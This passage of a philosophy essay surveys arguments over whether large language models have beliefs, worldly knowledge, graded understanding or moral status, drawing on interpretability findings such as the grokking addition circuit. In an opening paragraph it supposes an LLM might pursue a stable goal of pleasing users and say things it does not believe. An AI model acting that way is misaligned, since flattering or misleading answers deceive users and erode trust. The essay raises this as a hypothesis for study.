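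An LLM's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt. This was also a problem on Dennett's account of belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the most serious threat. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, though this doesn't help if the answers change within a session. Or the LLM might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. Researchers could test the second reply by checking whether the LLM's internal representation of a fact stays the same while its answers change.

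These arguments leave the question of action open and don't show that the agents of 2026 have settled it, although longer tasks give researchers more chances to see whether an agent keeps to the same view of the facts.

### Knowledge of words and knowledge of the world

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) distinguish two kinds of knowledge that an LLM might have. It has instrumental knowledge if it gives good answers across a wide enough range of tasks. They think LLMs may do this by inferring from the text what kind of task it contains, such as a translation or a summary. Worldly knowledge requires using a causal model of the things the answer is about. For example, you know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because you have a model of how such objects move.

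GPT-4 answered the question about the ball and the box correctly all ten times. When the wording was changed to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. This may be because it compared how plausible the two phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. GPT-4 is now an old model and ten trials are few, but the test is well designed because the physics is the same in both versions.

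Yildirim and Paul suggest, much as Sutskever did, that predicting text could lead to worldly knowledge because a network that compresses enough text may recover the processes that produced it. They admit that this involves "a leap of faith". Othello-GPT shows that something like this can happen, but in a small domain that its training games covered densely. Yildirim and Paul expect LLMs to have only partial worldly knowledge in most areas, because a detailed causal model takes a lot of computation and a rough one is good enough for most tasks.

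Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that even this concedes too much. They say that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who use them as tools. On their view, LLMs likewise perform our tasks and have no tasks of their own.

The comparison with a map depends partly on the word "model". An LLM is a model of language, but the claim in dispute is that it also contains a model of the world and uses that model to answer questions. That would make the LLM more like a traveller with a map than like the map. Doing other people's tasks doesn't rule out knowledge either. Before electronic computers, people worked full time doing calculations for astronomers, and they knew arithmetic.

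Their argument about causes is stronger. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red, will soon be able to predict the next colour, but may have no idea that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence. Goddu and colleagues conclude that no amount of prediction from observations can give someone the idea of making something happen. They think people develop this idea through experience of goal-directed actions, their own and other people's.

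Goddu and colleagues are right about the lights, but an LLM's training text differs from a sequence of lights because it describes what people did, what happened as a result, and why. If people can learn about causes partly from others' actions, an LLM might also learn something from descriptions of those actions. An LLM that edits a program and runs it also gets information about the effects of its own output. Goddu and colleagues would deny that this is action, since they don't regard LLMs as agents. But then their objection is about agency, and better causal predictions could never answer it.

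### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz replace the yes-or-no question with three grades of understanding, each tied to something researchers can find inside a network. A network has conceptual understanding if it represents the same thing in the same way under different descriptions. For example, researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated replies that identified it as the bridge.

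A network has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features to represent facts, for instance that Marie Curie was a physicist, or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. It has principled understanding if it has learned a rule that unifies many facts and it no longer depends on memorising them separately.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle of 113 steps. On this circle 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 steps take you once round and 13 steps further. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent, a sudden improvement known as grokking. The researchers had penalised large weights during training, which favoured a compact method over memorising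 examples.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

score(c) = sum over k of cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

where each frequency k determines how fast the angle goes round the circle. One frequency isn't enough to pick out the answer reliably. The table shows this for 55 + 71, using two frequencies chosen for illustration (the network used five).

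| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 (rounded) | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

Beckmann and Queloz think this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, since it unifies many facts, relies on true geometry and works for new cases. But it also closely resembles Kelvin's tide predictor, which adds oscillations of different frequencies too. Although the network found its method through training and Kelvin designed his machine, neither the network nor the machine can explain its method or apply it to another problem. So a network can reach the highest of the three grades and still lack most of what Hills requires.

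They acknowledge a related limitation. The circuit is fixed once training ends, so it shows "crystallized" understanding, not the "fluid" kind needed to find a new rule for a new problem. They thought LLMs were still weak at this, citing an earlier series of ARC puzzles. Astra's results in unfamiliar games are much better evidence of fluid understanding than anything they had.

They also stress that LLMs usually use several mechanisms at once, and that crude ones can override better ones. An LLM could therefore have a principled method for a sum and still get it wrong, or get it right by a cruder method. We should credit it with understanding particular tasks rather than with understanding in general.

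### More than one kind

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) suggests that machines may have new kinds of understanding rather than a lesser form of ours. Human understanding relies on compact causal models and needs little data, while LLMs exploit statistical correlations on a scale that people can't imagine. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call these correlations "spurious" if they gave LLMs abilities equivalent to ours. They compare such systems to new species, each suited to different problems. Statistical models would do best on problems that require a huge amount of recorded knowledge, and people would do best where there is little knowledge but the causes are clear.

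This could make it too easy to credit a system with understanding. If every successful predictor has its own kind of understanding, so does the tide predictor. In one of their own examples, the language model BERT did almost as well as people at choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing, which suggests it had used a shortcut rather than a new kind of understanding. A pluralist should at least require that a system still succeed after changes like this, and should say what each kind of understanding enables a system to do.

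### A falling glass

Suppose a system correctly predicts that a wine glass dropped on a stone floor will shatter. It could have learned this by association, which was the problem with the *Nature* comment's example of the glass and the pillow. So suppose also that it used an accurate causal model of falling objects. The accounts then have the following implications for whether the system understands.

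| What understanding requires | Verdict so far | Further fact that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a world model (step 3) | Yes | None |
| Grasping why it happens | Not yet | Whether it represents brittleness, and not only the movements of the glass and the pieces |
| Being able to use an explanation | Undecided | Whether it can explain the break and deal with a steel cup or deep snow |
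| Having beliefs that guide action | Undecided | Whether it consistently acts as if glass breaks, for instance by packing it carefully |
| Worldly knowledge | Yes, to some degree | How much of the causal structure its model contains |
| Being an agent and not a tool | No | Whether it has aims of its own and can act on them |
| One of three grades | Probably the first two | Whether it has one rule for brittle things or many separate cases |
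| One of several kinds | Possibly | Whether the model is compact and causal, as ours is, and how well its predictions survive changes |

Brittleness plays the same role here as primality did in the domino computer. Glass can hardly bend to absorb an impact, as a steel cup can, so cracks spread through it. A system that represents brittleness can also predict what will happen to a china plate or a sheet of ice.

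Researchers can investigate most of these further facts, often by changing the example and seeing whether the system still gets it right. Even if the system passed all such tests and explained its answers well, someone who thinks understanding requires agency could still deny that it understands. As Millière and Buckner observe, disputes about LLMs come from deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about what the system could do.

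### Experience and moral status

We can reach these verdicts without knowing whether the system feels anything. Searle would object, because his later work closely connected understanding with consciousness. Mitchell and Krakauer report a similar argument about the word "tickle". An LLM can use the word but has never had the sensation, and on this view understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation rather than to other words. As with rain and prime numbers, this is plausible for tickles but much less so for a breaking glass.

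By contrast, Trott wants a definition of language understanding that leaves out consciousness, and Beckmann and Queloz define their three grades of understanding without mentioning experience. If they are right, a system could understand a great deal without feeling anything.

Freire and colleagues survey a separate dispute, over whether an AI system could be conscious. Functionalists think that a system with the right organisation could be, whatever it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this possibility seriously, but argued that LLMs lacked several things consciousness might require, including unified agency and anything like a global workspace. Anthropic's work on the J-space has since made his claim about the workspace more debatable. Searle held that consciousness depends on biological causes, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that reproducing the functions of consciousness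 would not by itself establish that a system experiences anything.

In a 2020 survey, before ChatGPT was released, about 3 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82 percent rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 percent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25 percent that they would exist by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100.

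Whether a system has moral status, meaning that others can wrong or harm it, is a further question. Freire and colleagues note that attributing competence to a system doesn't imply that it has experiences or welfare. Goldstein and Levinstein mention another possible basis for moral status, that frustrating someone's desires harms them, though they add that consciousness may be necessary too. On that view, the evidence about whether LLMs have stable goals matters morally, but an LLM could understand why glass breaks without having any desires.

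If understanding requires experience, we need reason to think a system has experiences before we credit it with understanding, and those experiences would then be the main reason to care how we treat it. If understanding doesn't require experience, we can credit a system with it without knowing whether anything can go well or badly for that system. A lack of understanding doesn't rule out moral status either, since a newborn baby understands almost nothing and we can still harm it.
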